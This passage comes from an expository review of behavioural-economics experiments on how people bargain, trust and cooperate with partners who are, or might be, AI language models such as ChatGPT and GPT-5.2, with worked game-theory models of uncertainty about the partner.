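Karpus and colleagues described the partner only as AI software. People may have more definite expectations of a chatbot they have used. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) examined these expectations with a guessing contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, or shares it if there is a tie. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the target about 33. But if everyone works this out and chooses 33, the target falls to 22. Repeating this reasoning eventually brings the target to zero. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects the others to carry the reasoning further.

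In a number-choosing contest run by Barak and Costa-Gomes, 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six explained their choice by referring to the models' ability to reason. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. This expectation is odd, since cooperating doesn't increase the total prize money, but it fits the finding that people don't expect machines to be selfish.

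Both models actually chose 50, so any guess from 0 to 49 would beat them. A guess of zero, for example, makes the average 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. Students who chose zero won even though they had misjudged their opponents. People who see only their winnings could hold a mistaken belief about a machine for a long time.

The evidence for lower guesses is fairly weak. Every student played against other students before playing against the models, and may have understood the contest better by then. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded the session in which students had played this version of the contest first, the difference in average guesses shrank from 6 to 4 and was no longer significant. The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, are also long out of date, and people may expect something different from their successors.

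### Conversation and experience

Players who meet repeatedly can learn what to expect of each other. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants at two British universities played seven matches of the prisoner's dilemma. Each match had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so matches lasted five rounds on average. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. Most participants knew they were playing with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. One group could not chat with it, a second chatted with it before each match, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played with other people and chatted before every round.

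Players in this game can have reason to cooperate even if they don't care about their partner. Suppose a selfish player expects the partner to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect from then on. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points in each of five expected rounds, or 150. Defecting throughout earns 37 once and then 17 in each of the four remaining rounds, or 105. The selfish player should therefore cooperate. But if the partner would cooperate whatever happened, defecting throughout would earn 185, so the selfish player should defect.

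Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies people used by finding the mix of simple rules that best fitted their choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A grim trigger player cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the match.

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, chat before match | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
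|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds in which participants cooperated** | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

A single conversation before each match raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people cooperated slightly more with GPT-5.2 than with each other. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and it was 8 points overall but only 3 in the last three matches. The set-up could explain some of it, since people had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2 but only 40 seconds with each other, and the two groups attended different universities.

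The strategies people used are less certain than their cooperation rates, because always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all lead to the same choices until somebody defects. Only about 16% of rounds came after a defection when people chatted with GPT-5.2, compared with 28% when they chatted with a human. Participants may have been just as ready to retaliate against GPT-5.2 but had fewer occasions to do so.

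Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in almost every opening round, while people did so in 50% to 65%. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these matches, and the human was nearly always the first to defect. This looks like exploitation, though some players may have defected at the start because they didn't yet know what GPT-5.2 would do. Mutual cooperation rose with experience, from 34% of rounds in the first three matches to 52% in the last three. GPT-5.2 usually retaliated against defection, so participants could learn that exploiting it didn't benefit them.

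None of this shows that conversation or experience closes a gap between human and machine partners, because Anwar and Georgalos didn't measure how often the same kind of people cooperate with each other without chat. They draw on an earlier experiment between humans by Dvorak and Fehrler, which used the same basic payoffs. In that experiment, the computer misreported one move in ten and paid players according to the report, which made cooperation riskier, so the 26% who cooperated without chat can't be compared with the 49% who cooperated with GPT-5.2.

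Conversation may affect cooperation by changing what people expect their partner to do. When a participant or GPT-5.2 promised in the chat to cooperate if the other did, and the other then cooperated, the one who had promised kept the promise at least 94% of the time. People may also feel bound by their promises to a machine, or come to like the machine. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected GPT-5.2 to do, and they propose asking this as the next step.

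## Choosing when the partner is a machine with some probability

Most players in the experiments described so far knew whether their partner was a human or a machine. A player who doesn't know has to pick one action that will count in either case. The simplest model of this choice uses q, the probability that the player gives to the partner being a machine. The player works out what each action is worth against a human and what it is worth against a machine, then weights the two:

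value of an action = (1 − q) × value against a human + q × value against a machine.

A player's regard for the partner and expectations of how it will act both affect these values. Cooperating with a machine may be worth less to a player who thinks nobody receives the machine's money, or who expects the machine to defect.

An action that is better against both humans and machines is better for every q. Someone who would accept £3 from a known human and from a known machine should also accept it from a partner who could be either. Someone who would accept it only from a machine should switch from refusing to accepting at some value of q. Behaviour under doubt should therefore lie between behaviour in the two known cases.

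When players don't know whether their partner is human, a group's cooperation rate usually falls between its rates with known humans and known machines, but it can fall outside them. Suppose that out of 100 players, 40 cooperate only with humans, 40 cooperate only with machines and 20 never cooperate. Cooperation is then 40% with either kind of known partner. If each of the first 80 players cares more about the case in which they would cooperate, all 80 cooperate when the partner has a 50% chance of being a machine. A group average outside the two known rates therefore doesn't prove that anybody departed from the model. To prove that, a researcher needs the same person's choices with a known human, a known machine and an uncertain partner.

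Averages that fall between the two known rates are also hard to interpret, because the gap between those rates is often small. In the American prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues ran, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with a program. If cooperation under doubt were exactly halfway, at 42.5%, an experimenter would need about 900 people in each condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 49%. With 100 people in each, finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that doubt has no effect.

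### Doubt in the ultimatum game

The students in Zurich responded about a quarter as strongly to dice as to a person's choice, so suppose that *a*, Fehr and Schmidt's weight on being behind, is 1 with a human proposer and 0.25 with a machine whose beneficiary collects the money. When the responder is unsure, the two weights combine into

a = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.25 = 1 − 0.75q.

The lowest acceptable share of £10 is still 10a/(1 + 2a). This gives £3.33 from a known human, £1.67 from a known machine and £2.78 when q is 0.5.

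At even odds, the lowest offer this responder will accept is £2.78, which is closer to the human threshold of £3.33 than to the machine threshold. The responder refuses £2.50, the midpoint between the two thresholds, because accepting it is worth −2.50 if a human made the offer and only +1.25 if a machine did. The threshold doesn't fall to £2.50 until q, the probability that the proposer is a machine, reaches two-thirds. The responder's doubt also benefits a human proposer who knows that the responder sees even odds, because that proposer can offer £2.78 instead of £3.33 and keep the extra 55p.

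The offer can also change q. Suppose the responder starts with q at 0.3 and believes that programs offer £3 half the time and people offer it a tenth of the time. Seeing £3 raises q to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.07), or about 0.68. At 0.3 the responder would have wanted at least £3.04, but at 0.68 anything above about £2.47 is enough, so the responder accepts the £3. A responder who thinks of machines as fair would instead lower q after seeing a low offer.

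As a selfish proposer becomes more confident that the responder is a machine, the offer may drop suddenly rather than gradually. Suppose the proposer is splitting £10, humans refuse anything below £4, and machines accept any offer, even £0. If the responder is a machine with probability q, offering £4 earns a certain £6, while offering £0 earns £10q on average. Offers between £0 and £4 are never best, because humans would refuse them and machines would have accepted £0. The proposer therefore offers £4 when q is 0.6 or less and £0 when it is higher.

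This would be less abrupt if human responders differed in what they accept. If half of humans would accept £2, all would accept £4 and none would accept nothing, the best offer is £4 when q is below 0.5, £2 when it is between 0.5 and two-thirds, and nothing above that. Either way, human responders lose out. A proposer who offers nothing at q = 0.7 earns £7 on average, but the three in ten responders who are human all refuse. In those games both players leave with nothing, although they would have agreed on £4 if the proposer had known that the responder was human.

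### How a possible machine can support cooperation

Doubt can also make selfish people cooperate, provided that they play repeatedly and the machine is of the right kind. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player might earn 12 for defecting on a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Two selfish players who know that the game lasts ten rounds will both defect in round ten, because no later rounds depend on what they do. Their choices in round nine then can't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every earlier round.

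Now suppose that the partner is a tit-for-tat machine with probability q, and otherwise a human who always defects. Compare two plans. A player can always defect, or can cooperate until the partner defects or the last round arrives, and then defect. Over ten rounds the plans earn:

| | Tit-for-tat machine | Human who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 12 + 9 × 4 = 48 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
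| Cooperate first | 9 × 7 + 12 = 75 | 0 + 9 × 4 = 36 |

Cooperating first gains 27 if the partner is the machine and loses 4 if not. It pays when 27q is greater than 4(1 − q), which means when q exceeds 4/31, or 0.13. With T rounds the gain is 3(T − 1) and the loss is still 4, so the condition is

q > 4/(4 + 3(T − 1)).

The threshold is 0.57 for two rounds, 0.40 for three and 0.13 for ten. Cooperation is more attractive in a longer game because a player who risks one bad round can gain more good ones. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) gives the same condition for any set of payoffs.

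This example assumes that a human partner defects whatever happens. But Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that a selfish human would often do better by imitating the machine. Suppose Ann thinks her partner, Bob, may be a tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so if Bob defects while Ann is still cooperating, he reveals that he is an ordinary selfish player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. If Bob copies tit-for-tat instead, Ann still thinks he may be a tit-for-tat player. With enough rounds left, Bob earns more by getting 7 in each round of cooperation than by getting 12 once and 4 in every round after that. Ann has a similar reason to go on cooperating, so two selfish people may cooperate until shortly before the end.

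Kreps and colleagues prove that the maximum number of rounds in which anybody defects depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs above, their proof guarantees that Bob imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 2 + 10.67/q rounds remain. This threshold is about 23 rounds when q is 0.5 and 109 when q is 0.1. They say that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may well occur in much shorter games, but the proof does not guarantee it in a game of ten rounds.

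The doubt can be about what the partner knows. In an extension of the model, Ann knows that Bob is not a tit-for-tat player, but Bob isn't sure that she knows. Bob still imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to fool her, and she pretends to be fooled because she earns more that way. Two people who have each worked out that the other is human could therefore keep cooperating, as long as this isn't common knowledge. Common knowledge would mean that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

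Kreps and colleagues also replace the tit-for-tat player with one who enjoys mutual cooperation. Cooperation can then last until near the end of the game, but only if each player suspects the other of being this type. Even then, there is another equilibrium in which both defect throughout. The possibility that the partner is a tit-for-tat machine has a stronger effect because the machine's strategy commits it to answering cooperation with cooperation.

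A machine that cooperates whatever happens gives a selfish player no such incentive. Imitation is also not always good for the other player. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) introduced obstinate types into a bargaining game and found that participants mimicked them. If people suspect that some of the bargainers they meet are stubborn programs, they may gain by pretending to be one.

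### Tests with tit-for-tat computers

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model by changing participants' beliefs about their opponents. The payoffs had the same proportions as those in the example above. Each participant made 200 choices under one of four conditions, which Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel describe in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. One group played 200 single rounds with changing partners, so nobody could build a reputation. Another played 20 games of ten rounds, keeping the same partner throughout each game. The other two groups also played ten-round games, but one had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and the other had a 0.1% chance.

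Participants cooperated most when there was a 50% chance that their partner was a computer, and least when they changed partners every round. When the chance was 0.1%, their cooperation did not differ significantly from that in the ordinary ten-round games. By the end of the session, more than 60% of players in all three repeated conditions cooperated in the first round of a game, at least half did so for six rounds or more, and fewer than 10% did so in the last round. This matches the model's broad prediction that selfish players cooperate early and defect at the end.

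The result at 50% fits the calculation above, since 0.5 is far above the threshold of 0.13. But belief may not be the only cause. A tit-for-tat computer never defects first, so people who met one had fewer defections to retaliate against, whatever they believed. The first round tests belief most directly, because the partner hasn't done anything yet. In that round, cooperation was higher in the ordinary repeated games than in those with a 50% chance of a computer. The overall difference therefore comes from later rounds, where the effects of belief and of the computer's behaviour are hard to separate.

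The model also has to explain why people cooperated so much in ordinary repeated games, where nobody had mentioned a machine. Andreoni and Miller suggest "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that participants bring with them to the laboratory. In their group with changing partners, cooperation did not decline even after 200 single rounds. *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) reports an estimate from this experiment that about 20% of participants would have to be altruistic to account for the results. If these people return cooperation and punish defection, they act like the tit-for-tat machine. Their share already exceeds the 13% needed over ten rounds, so a further 0.1% chance of meeting a machine should add almost nothing.

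In *Conjecture, Uncertainty, and Cooperation in Prisoners-Dilemma Games*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) separately varied whether players thought the opponent might use tit-for-tat and whether they were unsure of the opponent's payoffs. Either kind of uncertainty promoted cooperation only in fairly restricted situations. Players cooperated much more than the theory predicted, and they cooperated more when they were certain of their opponents' payoffs. Embrey and colleagues describe this experiment as consistent with reputation building, but the last result seems to weaken that interpretation.

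Experiments without machines raise further problems for the theory. Cooper and colleagues found 22% cooperation in the later rounds of a series of one-shot games, and 52% and 57% in two successive ten-round games. Repetition raised cooperation, but individual players rarely followed the predicted pattern. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculated, cooperation should start at almost 70% and fall below 10% by the fifth round. Instead, it stayed above 50% through the ninth, and only three of 30 pairs played as the theory predicts. Embrey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cox and others in which first movers learned how their partners had played in an earlier game. This should have removed much of the doubt that supports reputation building, yet cooperation rose.

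People seem to respond to the balance of gains and risks even if they don't work through the full equilibrium. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated how likely a partner must be to cooperate conditionally before it is worth doing the same, much as in the two-plan example. They then compared a four-round game with an eight-round game whose payoffs made cooperation riskier, so that the required probability was the same in both. First-round cooperation was similar in the two games, mostly between 40% and 60%. In an eight-round game with the four-round game's safer payoffs, the required probability was lower and first-round cooperation rose to almost 90% with experience.

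However, people don't weight their choices precisely by q. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer they were told would follow the grim trigger strategy. This removes both doubt about the partner and any wish to be kind to a person. Only 1–3% of participants always chose as the rational model predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. If so few people optimize against a machine whose strategy they know, we shouldn't expect them to weight exactly by q when they know less.

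### A machine with an unknown strategy

Players who had a 50% chance of facing a tit-for-tat computer did not know whether their partner was human, but the theory being tested assumes that they knew how the computer would play. Someone who may be facing a language model often has to guess both whether the partner is a machine and how a machine would play. Let p be the probability that the partner, if it is a machine, plays tit-for-tat. The value against a machine is then itself an average, with weight p on tit-for-tat and 1 − p on whatever else the machine might do.

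Suppose that humans always defect, and so do machines that don't play tit-for-tat. If q is the chance that the partner is a machine and p is the chance that a machine plays tit-for-tat, the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat partner is q × p. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.2, this is 0.10, which is below the ten-round threshold of 0.13, so a selfish player should defect. A selfish player who also puts q at 0.5 but knows that a machine would play tit-for-tat should cooperate, because the chance is then 0.5, well above the threshold.

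If the other possible machine always cooperates, always defecting earns 120 from it over ten rounds, while cooperating until the last round earns 75. With q still at 0.5, cooperating first beats always defecting only if p is above 0.68. So a player who expects machines to keep cooperating even after a defection has less reason to cooperate than the table of payoffs suggests. Some of the people who defected first against GPT-5.2 in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment may have expected it to keep cooperating.

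The kind of machine can also matter in bargaining. In *An experiment with ultimatum bargaining in a changing environment*, Winter and Zamir (2005) mixed programs with human players of the ultimatum game. Some programs tended towards equal splits, and others left the responder a much smaller share. The humans' behaviour differed significantly depending on which programs were present. Players who meet the programs repeatedly can adjust to the offers and refusals they see, so this result doesn't tell us how people reason about a program they know nothing about.

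### Benefit of the doubt, and doubt as certainty

Even with a stated q and a known strategy, people may not weigh the two cases. They may give the partner the benefit of the doubt, treating a possible machine as human until they are sure. Or they may treat any chance of a machine as certainty. The responder from the ultimatum example would then have these minimum offers:

| Probability of a machine | Weighs both cases | Benefit of the doubt | Any chance counts as certainty |
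|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £3.33 | £3.33 | £3.33 |
| 0.1 | £3.25 | £3.33 | £1.67 |
| 0.5 | £2.78 | £3.33 | £1.67 |
| 0.9 | £1.97 | £3.33 | £1.67 |
| 1 | £1.67 | £1.67 | £1.67 |

These are extreme versions, and real people may lean only partly one way. At q = 0.1, weighing is almost impossible to tell apart from the benefit of the doubt, and at q = 0.9 it is hard to tell apart from certainty. An experiment that tests only one probability can therefore miss the difference.

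Players may also give a partner the benefit of the doubt because they weigh the gain from defecting against the strong guilt they would feel about exploiting a person. Suppose that defecting on a cooperative partner earns an extra £5, and that the guilt is as bad as losing £20 if the partner is human but zero if it is a machine. If q is the probability that the partner is a machine, defecting is worthwhile only when 5 is greater than 20(1 − q), or when q exceeds 0.75. Up to that point, the player treats the partner exactly like a human. Changing the stakes distinguishes this weighing from a rule of treating partners as human unless certain they are machines. If the extra money rises to £10, a player who weighs money against guilt switches to defecting at q = 0.5, but one who follows the rule doesn't change.

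People who want to keep the money without feeling guilty may find it convenient to treat a small chance that their partner is a machine as a certainty. Von Schenk and colleagues' participants seem to have chosen convenient beliefs about a machine's earnings. Andreoni and Miller's experiment gives some evidence against people treating small chances as certain. Players with a 0.1% chance of facing a tit-for-tat computer cooperated significantly less than those with a 50% chance, but should have cooperated at least as much if they had been certain of facing it. However, believing in that computer would have given them a reason to cooperate, and people would be most tempted to exaggerate a small probability when it gave them an excuse to be selfish.

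## Experiments in which the partner may not be a person

In the largest direct test, people treated a partner who might be a machine as they would treat a human. If they had weighed the two possibilities, they would probably have treated that partner a little worse than a known human and a little better than a known machine. In a smaller experiment, people cooperated less when others in their group might be asking an AI for advice.

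### ChatGPT deciding for a real person

Dvorak and colleagues recruited 2,905 people in the UK to play five games in random order: the ultimatum game, a trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a coordination game. In their trust game, the sender either keeps 2 units or passes them on, which turns them into 6. In the coordination game, both players pick one of five planets, earning 5 units each if they match and 2 each if they don't. The ultimatum and trust games have two roles each, so there were seven decisions in all.

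Players made each decision twice, first as someone with ChatGPT's support and then as the partner of such a person. They learned nothing about the results while playing. Afterwards, the researchers paired the players and paid both for one randomly chosen interaction. They had collected ChatGPT's choices in advance by giving the January 2023 version the same instructions that the players read.

Partners gave separate answers for a human and for ChatGPT under random takeover and open delegation, but only one answer under opaque delegation. Players in the opaque condition probably considered that a machine might be deciding, because they had just chosen whether to delegate their own decision in the same game.

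Dvorak and colleagues summarized the seven decisions in a "payoff index" by scaling each decision from 0 to 1 and taking the average. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma counts as 1, as does offering half the money in the ultimatum game. Despite its name, the index measures people's choices rather than their earnings. A higher minimum demand in the ultimatum game raises the index, which is questionable because high demands lead to more refusals, but reversing the scoring of this decision did not change the conclusions.

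| Partner | Payoff index |
|---|---|
| Human, when ChatGPT could take over at random | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT, after taking over at random | 0.65 |
| Human who could have delegated openly but did not | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT, after open delegation | 0.63 |
| Unknown, because delegation was opaque | 0.71 |

Players treated ChatGPT significantly worse than humans in both disclosed conditions. In an earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) simulated matches between players and estimated that the choices people made when playing with ChatGPT earned 6% less than those they made when playing with humans.

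Players treated ChatGPT only slightly worse when their partner had chosen to delegate to it than when it had taken over at random, and an index of their prosocial choices did not differ significantly between the two cases. When a partner had personalized ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, players thought it represented the partner somewhat better, but they didn't treat it any better.

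### The ultimatum and trust games

The next table combines random takeover and open delegation. All the differences are statistically significant, though some are small.

| Decision | Human partner | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trust game: senders who pass the money on | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: average amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
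| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picks Earth, the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

Proposers in the ultimatum game offered less when the responder was ChatGPT. They may have cared less about the person it represented, or correctly expected it to accept less. Responders demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human, whereas in the earlier experiments people accepted worse offers from a random device or a computer. Part of the reason may be that refusing ChatGPT's offer took money from someone. But a real student also profited from the dice in the Zurich experiment, and people still responded much more weakly to the dice than to a person's choice. Perhaps people expect ChatGPT, unlike dice, to know what a fair offer is.

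Trust fell the most, with the share of senders who passed their money on dropping by 12 percentage points. Their caution was partly justified, because ChatGPT returned little as a receiver. Receivers also sent back about 8% less when the money came from ChatGPT. Pessimism about what ChatGPT would do can't explain that, since they already knew the money had arrived. This drop was still much smaller than in the American trust game run by Karpus and colleagues, where people returned a machine's trust less than half as often as a human's. One likely reason is that keeping the money from ChatGPT left a fellow participant with less.

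In the coordination game, a player who helps their partner also helps themselves, so low regard for the partner can't explain the drop there. Players must have thought ChatGPT was less likely than a human to pick Earth, which was correct. In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT always cooperated, so any players who defected because they expected it to defect were mistaken. ChatGPT's involvement raised average earnings in that game, even though people treated it worse than they treated humans.

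### How strong is the evidence that doubt had no effect?

Dvorak and colleagues found that in every game, players under opaque delegation chose much as they did with partners they knew were human. Players also expected delegation to be common. They rated how likely others were to delegate at an average of 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4.

If players had weighed the chances that their partner was a person or ChatGPT, the index under opaque delegation would have been visibly lower than the actual 0.71. Open delegation gives the closest comparison, because there too the partner was either ChatGPT or a person who had chosen not to use it. The index there was 0.71 for such a person and 0.63 for ChatGPT. People delegated 41% of decisions when delegation was opaque, so a player who guessed this rate and weighted the two cases accordingly would have averaged about 0.68. A player who expected more delegation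 would have averaged less.

Dvorak and colleagues preregistered a one-sided test of whether the index falls under doubt, compared with humans in the random condition. The index rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71, so the test gave a p-value of 1.000 after correction for the number of tests. This means the data show no sign of a fall, but it doesn't show that the two values are equal. A confidence interval is more informative. The published averages and sample sizes imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.005 to a rise of about 0.04, which rules out a fall as large as the one caused by ChatGPT's known involvement. When the comparison is with a human who chose not to delegate, the margin of error is about 0.02 in either direction, so a fall to 0.68 is also unlikely.

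A more serious problem is that only players in the disclosed conditions answered for both kinds of partner side by side, which may have exaggerated the difference in how they treated them. If people who gave only one answer would treat ChatGPT just 0.03 worse than a human, weighing would predict a fall of about 0.01 under doubt, which this experiment could easily fail to detect. Testing this would have required some players to give a single answer for a partner they knew to be ChatGPT, and none did.

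The experiment gives good evidence that this kind of doubt does not do large damage, but weaker evidence that people treat a possible machine exactly as they treat a human. Players never learned how likely it was that their partner had delegated, so the experiment can't show whether they would still give partners the benefit of the doubt if they thought nearly everyone used ChatGPT.

### Hiding the machine and spotting it

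People delegated to ChatGPT slightly more often when their partner would not find out (41% of decisions) than when delegation was open (38%). Some may have foreseen that partners would treat ChatGPT worse. People also rated hidden delegation as slightly more appropriate than open delegation. They delegated most often when deciding whether to trust (55% when hidden, 51% when open) and least often in the stag hunt (28% and 24%). Players who delegated did not have to write a justification, so the overall rate may partly reflect a wish to save effort.

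Partners would have had trouble telling whether a decision came from a person or ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 other people pairs of decisions, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and paid them a bonus for identifying ChatGPT's. From the decisions alone, these people did no better than guessing in the ultimatum game, the trust game and the stag hunt, and worse than guessing in the coordination game.

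Raters beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where 56% of their answers were correct. ChatGPT always cooperated, so any decision to defect had to be the human's. If 56% of the humans cooperated, as in the main experiment, a rater who knew this rule would be certain in the 44% of cases where the human defected and would guess in the rest, for a success rate of about 72%.

When raters also saw written justifications, they identified ChatGPT's decision more often than chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT tended to write technically about expected payoffs, while people used simple language. The model dated from early 2023, and later models may not show this difference. The raters also had an easier task than a player who sees only a single offer of £4, because they could compare the two decisions and knew that exactly one was ChatGPT's.

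### Groups whose members may consult an AI

Atella-Suri and Kube tested the effect of the weaker doubt, about whether people have taken an AI's advice. In April 2026 they randomly assigned 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool to three conditions. In the first, 81 participants could not use AI and knew that nobody else in their group could. In the second, 80 could not use AI but read that "not every member was explicitly prohibited" from using it, so some might decide with its help. In the third, 80 were free to use AI. Everyone played the public goods game once and then the weakest-link game once.

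Atella-Suri and Kube expected people to see AI advice as strategic and self-interested, so they predicted lower contributions to the public good, where self-interest means giving nothing. They predicted more effort in the weakest-link game, because good strategists would see that everyone earns the most when all players put in the full 20 hours. Contributions fell as predicted, but effort also fell.

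| | Public goods: nobody may use AI | Public goods: others may | Weakest link: nobody may use AI | Weakest link: others may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What participants gave | 9.53 | 7.39 | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| What they expected others to give | 7.79 | 7.28 | 11.38 | 9.41 |
| What they thought appropriate | 7.26 | 6.47 | 10.98 | 8.85 |
| What they thought others found appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 | 10.05 | 9.03 |

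Contributions fell by 22% and effort by 18%. (Atella-Suri and Kube give these as 29% and 21%, because they divide the difference by the lower figure.) The reported p-values are 0.042 for contributions and 0.031 for effort. Atella-Suri and Kube say they used one-sided tests for their advance predictions, which makes it easier to find a significant effect in the expected direction. But effort fell, contrary to their prediction, so a one-sided test for a fall would not test that prediction. The reported averages and standard deviations imply two-sided p-values of about 0.07 for contributions and 0.05 for effort. Each result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a drop of more than 4 tokens or hours.

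In the public goods game, participants expected slightly less from others, but the difference was not significant. The amount they thought others would consider appropriate fell clearly, from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens. In the weakest-link game, participants expected others to put in significantly less, and they themselves considered a smaller amount appropriate.

Lower expectations may therefore explain most of the fall in effort but not the fall in contributions. When Atella-Suri and Kube controlled for beliefs, the difference in effort shrank from 2.2 hours to 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant. The difference in contributions remained at about 2.5 tokens, and stayed above 2 when they also controlled for how close participants felt to their group. However, participants stated all these beliefs after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choices.

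Participants also felt more distant from people who might use AI. On an 11-point scale of closeness, the average was 6.2 when nobody could use AI and about 5 when others could. The questions differed slightly, since participants rated their closeness to the whole group when nobody could use AI, but only to the members with permission when others could.

Conditional cooperators were about as common in both conditions, at 73% when nobody could use AI and 80% when others could. But they matched others less closely when others could use AI, giving about 0.80 tokens more for each extra token that the others gave on average, compared with 0.94 when nobody could. By these estimates, if others could use AI, a conditional cooperator gives about 0.75 tokens more to a group that contributes nothing, but about 2 tokens less to a group that contributes everything. This change in reciprocity could matter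 more over many rounds than in a single one. It is less certain than the fall in contributions because it appears only among participants whom Atella-Suri and Kube classed as conditional cooperators. Among all participants, the change was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

### Doubt about AI, or resentment at unequal rules?

The participants who gave less had learned both that others might be using AI and that they themselves were not allowed to. People may feel distant from those who have any privilege they lack, and may suspect that others will use it to get ahead. The Bonn experiment would probably have produced some of the same feelings if the privilege had been a calculator or a second look at the instructions.

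Participants who could use AI contributed 7.06 tokens and put in 10.84 hours on average, close to the figures for people who could not use AI while others could. Resentment at being left out can't explain the low contributions of those with access, but some of them may have asked an AI what to do. When Atella-Suri and Kube put the public goods game to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant 100 times, 95 of the answers were to contribute nothing. So the two conditions may have reached similar averages for different reasons. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell everyone that each member had the same chance of access to AI, and then vary that chance.

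The advice also depended on the model. Gemini 3 Fast recommended a full contribution in 54 of 100 attempts and nothing in 43. In the weakest-link game, it recommended the full 20 hours 95 times, while ChatGPT recommended zero hours 81 times. Participants who became more cautious in that game had good reason, because someone who puts in 20 hours earns nothing if even one other member follows ChatGPT's usual advice.

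In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) paired 484 online participants, mostly from the UK, to play a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. In some pairs, only one player had an on-screen chatbot, based on the language model Llama 3 8B, and both players knew which one had it. The assisted player still made the decision, and followed the chatbot's suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

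Knowing that the opponent had help did not significantly change what people did. In the trust game, 56% of first players trusted an assisted partner and 46% trusted an unassisted one. In the prisoner's dilemma, 34% cooperated with an assisted opponent, compared with 36% in the control condition. But each percentage comes from about 50 people or fewer. The prisoner's dilemma result is compatible with a fall in cooperation of around 20 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't contradict the one in Bonn.

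Shen and colleagues conclude that unassisted players saw assisted opponents as less warm and more competitive. The evidence on warmth is poor. First players in the trust game rated the second player as less warm than the second player rated them, probably because the second player could take all the money, but the gap was the same size when neither had an assistant. The evidence on competitiveness is somewhat better. In the prisoner's dilemma, players without the chatbot gave an average competitiveness rating of 0.69, compared with 0.56 from players who had it.

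Participants also rated the trust game least fair when the second player had the assistant, at 53 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 64 when nobody had an assistant and 67 when the first player had it. The second player can already take everything, so giving that player another advantage may have seemed unfair in a way that helping the first player did not. This supports the worry that unequal access affected people in Bonn, though first players were not significantly less trusting when the second player had the assistant.

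### Doubting that there is a partner at all

Players can also doubt that their partner is human even when the experimenter truthfully tells them so. In *Internet cautions*, Eckel and Wilson (2006) linked two laboratories over the internet and matched each participant with someone at the other site for a trust game. Eckel and Wilson (2004) had paired people at different universities in this way to guarantee that they were strangers. But with this method participants never see their partners, and some may not believe that their partners exist.

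Senders who did not believe that the receiver was real sent more money. Eckel and Wilson suggest that they were trusting the experimenter rather than a partner. If there is no receiver, the experimenter must decide how much money comes back, and a sender may reasonably think that a university researcher is less likely than an anonymous student to keep it all. A researcher who looked only at the amounts sent would wrongly conclude that these senders were unusually trusting of strangers.

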